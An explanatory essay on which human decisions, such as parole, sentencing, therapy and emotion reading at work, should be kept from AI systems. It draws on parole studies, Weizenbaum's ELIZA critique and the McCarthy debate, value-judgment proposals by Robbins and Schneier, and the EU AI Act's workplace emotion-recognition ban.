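# Which human social and decision-making capacities should be withheld from AI systems, and why

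## What it means to withhold a capacity from a machine

Withholding a capacity from an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deliberately keeping a task or decision in human hands, even when a machine could do it. Legislators do this when they ban a use of software, engineers when they decline to build a product, and institutions when they let a program advise but leave the decision to a person. The disputed capacities include social ones, such as reading another person's feelings or counselling someone in distress, and powers over people, such as passing sentence or choosing whom to kill in war. Many of the reasons for withholding these capacities depend on how badly machines currently perform, but some do not, and telling them apart takes work.

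Parole shows the difficulty well because researchers have measured how a machine compares with the people who now decide. A parole board rules on whether a prisoner who has served the minimum term may go home before the maximum. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) trained a statistical model on the records of 4,168 men whom the New York State board released between 2012 and 2015. The model used 91 facts, such as age, sentence and arrest history, to predict which men would be arrested again within three years. Laqueur and Copus then ranked all the men who had come before the board by predicted risk and estimated the effect of releasing the lowest-risk men first. The board had granted parole in just under 20% of cases. By their estimate, it could have more than doubled that rate with no rise in arrests, either for violent felonies or overall.

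This result is open to doubt because nobody knows what the men who stayed in prison would have done outside, and the board may have noticed something in the hearing room that the records lack. Laqueur and Copus therefore tested the model on men whom the board had refused and who later left at the end of their sentences. It predicted their arrests accurately overall, though it slightly underestimated violent ones. They also reran the estimate assuming that the refused men were twice as dangerous as predicted, and found that the board could still have doubled its releases. The model does better than the board on the narrow question of who will be arrested again.

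Even so, Laqueur and Copus say they are not advocating using it to decide cases. New York law lets the board consider factors other than risk, including retribution, and even a perfect forecast of arrests can't determine how many years a robbery deserves. A person has to decide that, and the prisoner must be able to make his case to a person.

Louisiana has done the opposite. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners whom a scoring tool called TIGER rates as low risk can have a parole hearing. Keith Jones, a former parole board member, asked why the state would have a board under the new law. ProPublica, reporting with Verite News, described Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair. Two months before his hearing, the prison informed him in writing that his "moderate" score had made him ineligible. Most of the score comes from facts he cannot change, such as his age at first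 arrest, and none of it comes from what he has done in prison. In 2021, the board had voted unanimously to release Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar record.

### Capability and authority

Jones was complaining about a loss of authority. *Capability* is what a system can do, and how well. *Authority* is the right to make a decision that binds or affects others, whether or not one would decide well. People often have one without the other. A spectator with a slow-motion replay on his phone may know that the ball crossed the line when the referee, who was looking the other way, does not. The referee still has the right to decide, even if he is wrong. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation that every doctor on the ward thinks sensible, and the doctors' better knowledge gives them no right to proceed.

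The philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but argues that nothing follows about who should rule without a further premise. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a 2006 exchange at Cato Unbound, he raised the same objection to the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best about policy. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us".

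Caplan has a point, and it limits what the distinction between capability and authority can establish. Capability is often a condition of authority. A league drops a referee who keeps missing goals, for example, and a hospital stops a surgeon whose hands shake. Showing that expertise is not enough for authority does not show that anything else is, and theories of political authority disagree about what would be. Estlund rules out only inferring authority from expertise alone. The New York figures are strong evidence against the board's ability to forecast, but they don't settle who may keep a man in prison.

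A legislature can also give an instrument more authority without improving it. One of TIGER's creators told ProPublica that it was meant to match prisoners with classes and counselling. The 2024 law uses the same score to deny some prisoners a parole hearing.

### Not building, forbidding, and keeping the last word

The most thorough way to withhold a capacity is never to build the system, or to exclude it from the decision entirely. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026), a framework for managers, calls such arrangements "pure human" and treats them as a deliberate choice for decisions in which a machine's contribution would do damage, for instance by adding false precision or making an exchange between people less meaningful. Abstention also rules out uses that nobody objects to. Laqueur and Copus used their model only to audit the board, and without it New York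 would have had no estimate of how many low-risk men it was holding. Abstention is also hard to keep up once general-purpose models exist, because a model that nobody designed to assess prisoners can still assess them if someone asks.

A second way to withhold a capacity is to allow the technology but forbid a particular use of it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces this approach to a French law of 1978, which banned relying solely on automated profiling for certain decisions about human conduct. Later proposals vary in strictness. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decisions in advance, and a right to exclude machines from some kinds of decision altogether. Only exclusion takes the choice away from the person affected, who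 might have preferred the machine. As a small example of this drawback, the legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024) notes in *Automation Rights* that California prohibits AI systems that monitor driving safety even for drivers who opt in. A ban also needs a workable boundary, and *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is already unclear in places.

The mildest way to withhold a capacity from a machine is to let it advise and reserve the final decision for a person. Pennsylvania's parole board worked this way in the case that *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (2017) evaluated, using the forecasts to inform its own rulings. This arrangement seems to keep the machine's accuracy while leaving a person answerable for the result. But "human oversight" covers two different positions, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective*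 (2026) compares to a gate and a switch. No decision exists until the person at the gate acts, whereas the person at the switch has only a veto, because the process runs by default unless she interrupts it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that decays into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises. A person cannot approve every action of an AI agent that takes a long series of actions on its own. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can also shift an operator's attention, confidence and sense of responsibility while the operator keeps formal authority, a recurring problem in human review of automated decisions. In Louisiana before 2024, for example, the TIGER risk score was one factor among several in parole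 decisions. Tony Marabella, a former judge on the parole board, paid more attention to what a prisoner had accomplished, while some of his colleagues, who had the same formal power, refused everyone with a moderate or high score.

### Three kinds of objection

An *accuracy objection* is that the machine does the task badly. It can be a decisive reason to withhold a capacity today, but it no longer applies if the machine improves. An *objection in principle* would stand even if the machine decided as well as the best person. People who dislike a use of AI often raise both objections at once, so it helps that two researchers have tried to separate them.

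Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults to rate occupations drawn from a list of 940, first for AI as it is and then for an imagined AI that outperforms people at lower cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, so much of the resistance was about performance. For a small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, the imagined improvement made no difference. The survey records opinions about machines that most respondents have never encountered, and it cannot show that those opinions are right. But it does show that people other than philosophers object to some automation in principle, and that these objections are narrower than general unease about AI would suggest.

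Such an objection could rest on a distinction the economist Daniel Susskind draws in *What Will Remain for People to Do*, between the outcome of a task and the process that produces it. Once machines achieve better outcomes, any moral reason to keep a person in charge must come from the process. Susskind lists several candidates: that only people are capable of moral judgment, that only people can bear responsibility, and that there is a kind of solidarity in one human being judging another. He also warns that some arguments that look like these are really about outcomes, such as the argument that a human should decide because people can explain themselves. Doctors pressed about a diagnosis soon fall back on instinct and experience, and a machine may eventually give clearer reasons.

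Susskind thinks that anyone who gives some weight to outcomes must eventually accept the machine, because at some point its results will be good enough to outweigh everything else. This seems to overlook that for many decisions the possible gain is limited. A forecast of rearrest, for example, can't be better than perfect, and a person who values a human hearing more than the entire gain from perfect forecasts can refuse the machine indefinitely. Susskind also warns that as results improve, people who say outcomes are irrelevant will have to ask themselves whether they mean it, and this is harder to dismiss.

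The best-known objection in principle is that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The slogan appears on a page supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image of the page to a social media post of February 2017. The person who posted it later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original, and IBM's archivist searched for the presentation without success. IBM's own website now nevertheless uses the line as the epigraph to *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), crediting it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

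The slogan's argument is not about error rates, so a more accurate computer would not answer it. People do seem to want someone to be accountable. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) cites research in which people who witness a moral wrong want someone to question and, in the end, to blame. However, the inference has a gap. If a computer cannot answer for a decision, someone else must, but they need not have made the decision themselves. A law could name who is responsible in advance, such as the manager who installed the system or the firm that sold it. This is harder than it sounds, because accountability spread over a whole organisation often ends up with nobody, according to Guy Pearce, a consultant quoted by Bonderud. The argument's strength therefore depends on institutions, and better liability rules could weaken it.

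Some objections fit neither description because they concern what delegation does to people over the years. The first is the loss of skill. Human-factors researchers have studied it since Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) cites as the classic text. One of Bainbridge's ironies is that operators lose their daily practice to automation but are still expected to step in when something goes badly wrong. An institution that has lost its skilled people then becomes dependent on the system because it can no longer take the work back. Delegation may also concentrate power. About 13,000 Louisiana prisoners, nearly half the total, have moderate or high TIGER scores, though not all would otherwise qualify for parole. Whoever sets the cut-off now decides all the eligible cases among them at once, whereas a board had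 to look at each.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which humans permanently lose influence over the future without any disaster triggering the loss. Delegation alone does not amount to this, the paper adds, because people may keep real decision rights, alternatives to the machine, and institutions able to reverse the arrangement. Unlike objections about accuracy, these long-run objections grow stronger as the machine improves, because people check a poor adviser and stay in practice but have little reason to do either when the adviser is very good.

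### The case for handing decisions over

A strong objection to withholding decisions from machines is that human deciders are biased and inconsistent, and other people suffer when we insist on keeping them. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society*, Sunstein (2023) distinguishes bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation in judgments of similar cases. Algorithms can reduce both. He reports that judges deciding on bail show one bias tied to the current offence and another tied to the defendant's mugshot, and that doctors deciding whom to test for heart attacks have similar failings. In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) acknowledges that algorithms can also perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or through what they predict. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that officials should compare a digital system with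 the human process it would replace, rather than with perfection.

Lobel goes furthest in favor of automation. She notes that lawmakers have produced hundreds of proposals to restrict AI and virtually none to require it, and she attributes this partly to a preference for the status quo. To correct it, she proposes a right to demand automation, and a duty to provide it, wherever machines outperform people. She argues that in some circumstances the law should even prohibit human intervention. She cites the precedent of aviation, where aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying.

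This reply nearly settles objections about accuracy, once the evidence is in. Against objections in principle, it instead identifies the harm done by withholding the capacity. If the New York estimates are right, the board kept thousands of men in prison over a four-year period whom it could have released without making the public less safe, and anyone who defends the board's authority owes those men an explanation.

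The reply has limits. Lobel's standard is success in reaching agreed goals, but people disagree about the goals of parole. Her pilots give up the controls but remain in command of the aircraft, so the example supports delegating a task better than it supports delegating authority. A machine is also not the only remedy for a bad decision-maker. New York's release rate rose to 31% in 2017 and 44% in 2018, though nobody had handed the decision to an algorithm. Laqueur and Copus mention two possible causes from around that time, the governor's replacement of several commissioners and press attacks on the board.

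### One question for every case

One way to test an objection to giving a machine some capacity is to ask whether it would still hold if the machine were as accurate as the best person. To answer, an objector has to say what the complaint is. The benchmark is the best person because an objector faced with a mediocre human board can always ask for a better one. An objection that passes the test is sound in principle, but this does not settle whether to withhold the capacity, since withholding it may do too much harm, and the long-run objections need to be weighed separately.

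A more accurate tool would answer some of the complaints about Louisiana's law but not others. Experts told ProPublica that a tool of this kind can predict that 40 prisoners in a group of 100 will reoffend without showing which 40. A tool that could identify them would answer that objection. Greater accuracy would also partly answer the complaint that TIGER ignores rehabilitation, because a better tool would count a prisoner's efforts wherever they helped predict reoffending. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, objects that scoring people on their work history makes the poor less eligible for parole than the rich. If work history does predict reoffending, greater accuracy will not answer her objection and may make the disparity worse. In 2021, a board member asked Alonzo Allen whether he could prove the assessment of him wrong. He said he could, and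 the board let him go. A perfect predictor might have released him too, but without a hearing he would have had no chance to dispute the assessment.

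## Weizenbaum's case against computer judges and computer therapists

The idea that a machine should not make some decisions, even if it might make them correctly, goes back at least to Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13. In 1966 he had described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and people's reactions to it disturbed him enough that he began to ask which jobs computers should not have. His two main examples were psychiatrist and judge.

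### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

Users conversed with ELIZA by typewriter, and the program built its replies largely from their own words. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained the method by imagining a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to seem sympathetic, the foreigner asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without needing to know what "unhappy" means.

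The program did the same thing by rule. It scanned each sentence from left to right for keywords, and each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence and rules for assembling a reply. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", one template matched any words, then "you", then any words, then "me", which split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The matching rule used only the third piece, putting the stock phrase "What makes you think I" before it and "you" after it to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If the user had typed "admire" instead of "hate", the program would have copied that word into the same slot.

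The program ranked some keywords above others. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have someone in mind, and the program could then ask who it was. When it found no keyword, it made an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come there, and later talks about her father. When she types only "Bullies", the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which reads like a shrewd connection.

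Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric interview because a psychiatrist can seem to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the doctor has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum was clear from the start that the understanding in such an exchange comes from the patient.

Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so that she could use it in private, according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* In 1967, he admitted he had not realised that a short session with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

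Teaching notes from the University of St Andrews list therapists' suggestions of automated therapy among the reactions that shocked Weizenbaum. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) published *A computer method of psychotherapy* in February 1966, a month after the ELIZA paper appeared. Their programs, unlike Weizenbaum's, were meant to help patients. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist, thought that mental hospitals already dehumanized patients by herding them together in their thousands, and that computers might restore some individual attention. The astronomer Carl Sagan also looked forward to automated therapy.

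Weizenbaum was alarmed that ELIZA could offer such patients only the appearance of sympathy. He wrote in 1977 that its only power was to deceive, and that no humane therapy should rest on deception. He also saw a danger beyond the clinic. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) quotes a passage in which he compared ELIZA's users to officials who must act on a computer's output. Both have to judge whether the output should be believed, and ELIZA had shown how easily a machine can create an "illusion of understanding".

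Deception is a reason to withhold a capacity from a machine only if the machine merely imitates that capacity. If a program really understood its patients, the objection would no longer apply. Weizenbaum's book makes a more ambitious argument.

### The argument of 1976

Readers have to assemble the argument themselves, because Weizenbaum spread it over nearly 300 pages of history, polemic and computer theory. It goes roughly as follows:

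1. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle write down. Choosing is the product of judgment, which takes in things that are not mathematical, such as emotions.
2. A computer's intelligence has no obvious upper limit, but a computer learns about the world differently from a person. Its intelligence will therefore always be alien to a certain range of human affairs.
3. Some tasks within that range, such as judging a defendant or treating a psychiatric patient, demand wisdom.
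4. Nobody knows how to make a computer wise.
5. People therefore ought not to give computers these tasks, even where the computer would reach the correct decision.

The distinction in the first step follows the summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*. Readers most often misread the second step. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum protested that he had never limited a computer's power to reason. His point was about its "socialization", his term for the knowledge it acquires from its experience of the world. A human judge has been a child and has probably been ashamed of something, and brings that experience to a sentencing hearing. Weizenbaum was still making this point two months before he died in 2008, when he told a panel at Davos that an artificial companion "was never a child".

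In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, drew a slightly different argument from the book. The argument's moral premise is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. Its other premise is that computers can't grasp the parts of human experience that language cannot describe, so handing human problems to them causes people to be treated that way. Buchanan accepted neither premise as it stood. He pointed out that people sometimes want others to treat them as anonymous units, as when they vote.

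Weizenbaum stated his conclusion in two ways that are not equivalent. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) reproduces a passage that ends with his observation that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". From this he infers only that "we ought not now" to give computers tasks that demand wisdom. Wisdom in this sense is a capability, though an unusual one, so the objection is about accuracy, judged by a demanding standard. Because Weizenbaum says "now" in both statements, the objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer.

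A few lines earlier, Weizenbaum had made a much stronger claim. He allowed that computers may sometimes reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". If this is true, the objection applies to any future machine, even a perfectly accurate one.

Weizenbaum remarked in the same passage that computers can flip coins in very sophisticated ways. The comparison has some force, because a judge who convicts a guilty man by tossing a coin has still wronged him. But the coin is right by luck, while a machine that matched the best judge in case after case would have to be responding to something in those cases. Weizenbaum needed to explain why a defendant should object to being judged on that basis.

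His writings suggest two answers, the first being that nobody could argue with the result. In a 1972 essay quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he worried that "no human is any longer responsible" for a computer's output, which leaves no grounds for challenging it. This is a serious complaint, but it concerns how people build and use programs. Buchanan noted that a program becomes less dangerous if it can explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, proposed that a human should be responsible for any act of a machine until someone can explain what it would mean for the machine to take responsibility itself.

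The other answer is that the machine has never lived a human life. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg found this the only persuasive part of an argument he thought was otherwise mostly assertions of faith. In *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976), a review he sent to the *New York Times*, he argued that compassion and judgment need "the life-long experience of having been human", which includes having shared love. He thought machines were unlikely to have that experience and that it would be undesirable to offer it to them.

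Kuipers agreed that an enormous cultural gulf would separate people from any intelligent computer, but drew a more modest conclusion. Psychiatrists need to share a good deal of culture with their patients, and judges with the people in court. A computer without that shared culture would be unsuitable for either job, which Kuipers meant as a technical judgment "rather than as a moral judgment". This seems the right reading of step 2 taken alone. If the gulf makes the machine decide badly, the objection is about capability, and anyone who still objects to a machine that decides well despite the gulf has to explain why its lack of a childhood matters.

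The gulf has also narrowed since 1976. Today's language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they share much more culture with their users than any program Weizenbaum knew, though they got it from text rather than from growing up among people. This change weakens Lederberg's version of the argument less than Kuipers's, but Lederberg's is also the version that most needs a further premise.

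### Two kinds of computing to renounce

Weizenbaum also described two general classes of projects that he thought computer scientists should refuse to build. The first are projects that ought to disgust "every civilized person", such as a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to a computer. This class includes machines that substitute for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" (quoted in Buchanan), such as automated therapists. The second are projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping.

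Neither class has worked well as a guide. Buchanan objected that almost any interesting research on energy or transport has unforeseeable side effects. Lederberg took the fear of wiretapping seriously, but pointed out that speech recognition might also free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words. Speech recognition is now an ordinary feature of phones, and the comment on this example in the University of St Andrews notes is "Sorry Joe, AI is out there". Its adoption does not show that Weizenbaum was wrong about the eavesdropping.

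The first class relies on disgust, which does not explain why something is objectionable. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, thinks Weizenbaum is eloquent on the need for moral limits to science but weaker on the basis for them. People once felt disgust at the dissection of corpses. To judge whether disgust at machine therapy is warranted, one has to ask what harm the therapy would do or whom it would wrong. John McCarthy put that question to Weizenbaum directly in the spring of 1976.

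### McCarthy's question

McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, wrote a hostile draft review of Weizenbaum's book. McCarthy (1976) argued that Weizenbaum's attack on the mechanistic view of life, if taken literally, would rule out medicine and experimental biology, though he doubted that Weizenbaum meant it literally. He also could see no objection to a machine that treated psychiatric patients if it cured them.

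Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that severs connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders. He asked what harm it did to the patient and to the surgeon. Surgeons, he argued, must think of a patient as flesh while they operate, but many end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that therapy by computer would similarly lead the patient to "regard himself as a mere object". He believed that a society that accepted such therapy would also absorb an image of what it means to be human, and that the harm to its culture would be too great to justify.

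Two days later, McCarthy (1976) rejected the comparison in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He argued that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of a personality, then it does not cure people, and there is no need to speak of cures that do too much harm. He conceded that there was no therapy program he would support, and that work on one was premature until researchers understood mental processes better. But he asked whether it was immoral even to try, given medicine's usual precautions for testing a treatment's effectiveness and side effects.

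This reply is stronger than it looks, because if treatment by a machine damages a patient's view of himself, that damage is a side effect researchers can look for. They could question patients before and after treatment and compare them with the patients of human therapists. If they found no damage, that part of Weizenbaum's objection would fail. Daniel Susskind warns that some arguments about process are really about outcomes, and his warning applies to much of what Weizenbaum wrote in this exchange.

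The harm to culture is harder to test, because a trial in which every patient recovers could still miss a slow change in how society thinks about people. Like the loss of skill that follows automation, this harm would grow as machine therapy improved and more people used it.

Neither man proved his case. Weizenbaum feared that patients would be damaged but gave no evidence of it. ELIZA doesn't provide any either, since its users could credit a machine with human qualities without thinking less of their own. He also didn't compare patients at a terminal with patients on Colby's crowded wards, who might have more reason to feel like objects.

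McCarthy tried to refute the claim that computers must remain alien by pointing to people who are both deaf and blind, yet develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. But such people have human bodies and grow up in the care of other human beings. Their example shows that human understanding can survive the loss of two senses, not that it can arise in something that never had a human life. In his discussion of the word "cure", McCarthy also assumes that whatever matters in therapy will show up as a benefit or harm to the patient, which Weizenbaum's point about culture was meant to deny. Researchers have since run trials of therapy chatbots, and some legislatures have restricted them, but a trial that measures symptoms does not settle this disagreement.

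Weizenbaum had ended his response with "No wonder we talk past one another", and McCarthy ended his by proposing a public debate at MIT.

Neither man discussed the difference in authority between a judge and a therapist. A judge's sentence binds the defendant, but a therapy patient can ordinarily ignore the therapist's advice or stop coming. An argument about who has the right to decide can therefore be a reason to bar computer judges but have no bearing on computer therapists. Even if a machine therapist did as much good as the best human one and left its patients' self-respect intact, some patients would still want to talk to a person who has been unhappy too. That is a good reason for them to choose a human therapist, but a much weaker reason to forbid other people from using the machine.

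### Drawing the line at value judgments

More recent writers have looked for a limit on machine decisions that does not depend on what a machine has experienced. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), the philosopher Scott Robbins bases the limit on what the machine outputs, which he sorts into three types. Descriptive labels, such as "man" and "black bag", say what is in a picture. Thinly evaluative labels, such as "bad", condemn without describing. Thickly evaluative labels, such as "suspicious" and "dangerous", describe and condemn at once. He would restrict machines to description, so that a person always decides which facts about someone justify a verdict.

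Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn't do*, gives four reasons for the restriction, and some hold up better than others under the test of the perfectly accurate machine. One is that nobody can say how effective a machine's evaluations are. If this is right, it undermines the test, because "as accurate as the best judge" has no clear meaning when there is no agreed answer to check a sentence against. The same is true of human judges, but people appoint them anyway, partly because judges give reasons that others can dispute. Robbins replies that "contemporary AI" cannot provide the considerations that would justify its evaluations. The word "contemporary" limits this claim just as "now" limited Weizenbaum's. Language models already write out reasons on request, and the current dispute is over whether those reasons produced the answer.

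His other two reasons do not depend on how well machines perform. He argues that machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires, and that they should not be in a position to change our values. One can see how such a change would happen. If a police force relied for ten years on software that marked people as suspicious, new officers would learn what "suspicious" means from the software. People would also argue with it less often as it came to seem more reliable.

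Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, draws a similar line between questions of fact and questions of judgment in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025). He says that anyone would use the more accurate tool to decide whether a tumour is cancerous, but that immigration policy has no single right answer because it depends on what a society values. Once people have settled the rules, machines might apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

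His medical example is less purely factual than he suggests. A scan often yields a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a surgeon operates. Lowering that threshold catches more cancers but leads to more needless operations. One of Schneier's readers, commenting as Colin, made the related point that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do, and a society could still understandably find those deaths less acceptable.

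A borderline case helps show what the two proposals can do. A man has been standing near the entrance of a railway station for forty minutes, in view of a camera. Discussing a similar example, Robbins says the machine should report that the person is "loitering" and "solitary" and leave a human to conclude that the person is suspicious. But "loitering" means hanging about without a good reason, and people don't apply it to a commuter whose train is late. Robbins has therefore put a thickly evaluative word among the descriptions that are supposed to be safe to leave to machines.

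He could repair the example by having the machine report only that a man has stood within ten metres of the door for forty minutes. That is better, but the guard still receives a selection of facts, which includes people who stand still and leaves out people who hurry. If a manager chose that criterion and can defend it, a person still controls the evaluation, as Robbins wants. If the software learned what to report from the guards' past stops, its selection reflects their opinions about who looks suspicious, even though its reports mention only distances and times. Robbins worries about neighbourhoods where people call the police because a passer-by is black, and a purely descriptive output could reproduce that prejudice without anyone noticing.

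Schneier's version depends on the software recognising which cases are hard. The station could make loitering a question of fact by adopting a rule, such as that nobody may stay longer than half an hour without catching a train. The machine would then be right every time by definition, even when it reported a father waiting for his daughter's delayed train. Schneier would want a person to handle that case, but the software first has to recognise it as a hard one, and the man's reason for waiting does not appear on camera, so somebody has to go over and ask him.

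Most practical questions involve both facts and values, so the distinction between the two is a poor way to sort questions. It is more useful as a requirement that people choose the criteria and remain available to hear the exceptions. That requirement is substantial for a court, and a machine's accuracy would not satisfy it.

Robbins's line restricts computer therapists very little. ELIZA hardly evaluated anything. It asked users to say more about their families and whether coming to it would help, and a program that does only this stays on the permitted side of the line. Schneier's division doesn't clearly exclude it either. ELIZA would pass even though it frightened Weizenbaum into writing his book, because he was troubled by people confiding in it as if someone were there.

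## The European ban on reading emotions at work and in school

Emotion recognition software guesses what people feel from signals they give off whether they choose to or not, such as a frown or a catch in the voice. Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans most uses of this software on employees and students, but the Act allows it almost everywhere else. Legislators justified the ban on the grounds that the science was weak and that workers and students are in a poor position to resist the people who would be reading their emotions. Better software would resolve the scientific objection, but it would leave the employer's power unchanged or increase it.

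### From a face to a label

An emotion recognition system starts by recording a person's face, voice, heartbeat, typing rhythm or electrical brain activity. Software then reduces the recording to features, which for a voice might be pitch, loudness and pace. For a face, they might be the movements in the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible muscle action (4 is a lowered brow, 12 a raised corner of the lips). A statistical model compares the features with labelled examples from its training and produces a label with a score, such as "anger, 0.83".

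Those labels often come from people who watched the recordings, not from the people in them. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* describes a study of more than six million internet videos in which human raters supplied the labels. A model trained this way learns to predict which emotion an onlooker would see in a face. If onlookers regularly mistake concentration for anger, the model will repeat the mistake and still score well on any test labeled by similar onlookers.

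Engineers know how to fix measurements spoiled by poor lighting or a bad phone line, but inferring a feeling from a movement is harder. People scowl when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating or have gas, and a model that receives only the face has no information about the cause. A score of 0.83 doesn't help, because it measures how well the features fit the training examples, and the fit can be excellent when the person is only concentrating.

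### What Article 5(1)(f) forbids

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published its interpretation in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

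The first condition of the ban is that someone sells the system, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it. The ban therefore applies to the software company as well as the employer.

To be banned, a system must also infer emotions. The European Commission interprets "emotions" broadly, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Physical states such as pain and fatigue do not count, so a camera that warns a lorry driver that he is falling asleep is legal. Merely detecting an expression is also allowed. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but not to infer that they are happy. Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, but the Commission limits the ban to systems that use such data, based on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The ban therefore covers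 software that judges an employee's mood from the rhythm of her typing, but not software that judges it from the words of an email.

The same definition covers intentions, which the ban does not mention either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* gives the example of software that analyses an employee's face in meetings and detects that she intends to resign, and finds it unclear whether the law bans this. The Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering intentions too.

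The third condition is that the system is used at work or in education. A workplace can be a warehouse, a car or a video call, and the ban protects job applicants and volunteers as well as staff. Education includes every level from primary school to vocational training. A language-learning app that reads emotions is legal for someone studying at home, but not when a school requires its pupils to use it. Exam software may track where a student looks, but it may not infer whether she is anxious.

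Finally, the ban applies only if the system has no medical or safety purpose. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer may measure the stress of workers who handle dangerous chemicals, provided nobody uses the data to judge their performance, but may not monitor stress in general or screen staff for burnout or depression. Fines for breaking any of the Act's prohibitions run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and consent is no defence, according to *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

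Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as "high-risk". Companies may sell and use it if they disclose its use and meet requirements including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission proposed delaying these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited practices deployer guide* explains, but did not propose changing the ban. Addicting Info's *The EU AI Act explained* describes new 2027 deadlines under the resulting amendment.

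### One call, two voices

The ban allows a bank to use software that detects anger in a customer's voice during a call and alerts the agent to slow down and apologise. The European Commission gives almost this example and says that the ban does not apply because the customer is not at work. The system still counts as high-risk.

The recording also contains the agent's voice. Ten minutes into the call his pitch has risen too, and if the bank runs the same model on his half, it gets "irritation, 0.71". His supervisor receives a weekly chart of these readings. This use meets every condition of the ban, because the bank is using a system that infers emotion from a voice, at work, for no medical or safety purpose. The Commission would let the agent see his own readings for training, as long as they never reach the personnel department or affect his prospects. But Article 5(1)(f) contains no such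 exemption, and a court might not accept it.

Because the ban forbids a technique, the bank could still use other methods to help supervisors spot agents who are losing patience. It could transcribe the call and have a language model judge the agent's temper from his words, since the Commission does not count text as biometric data. It could also rank its agents by how angry their callers sound, which would not require inferring any agent's emotion. The ban seems not to cover either scheme, though privacy law and the Act's other rules on managing workers would still apply.

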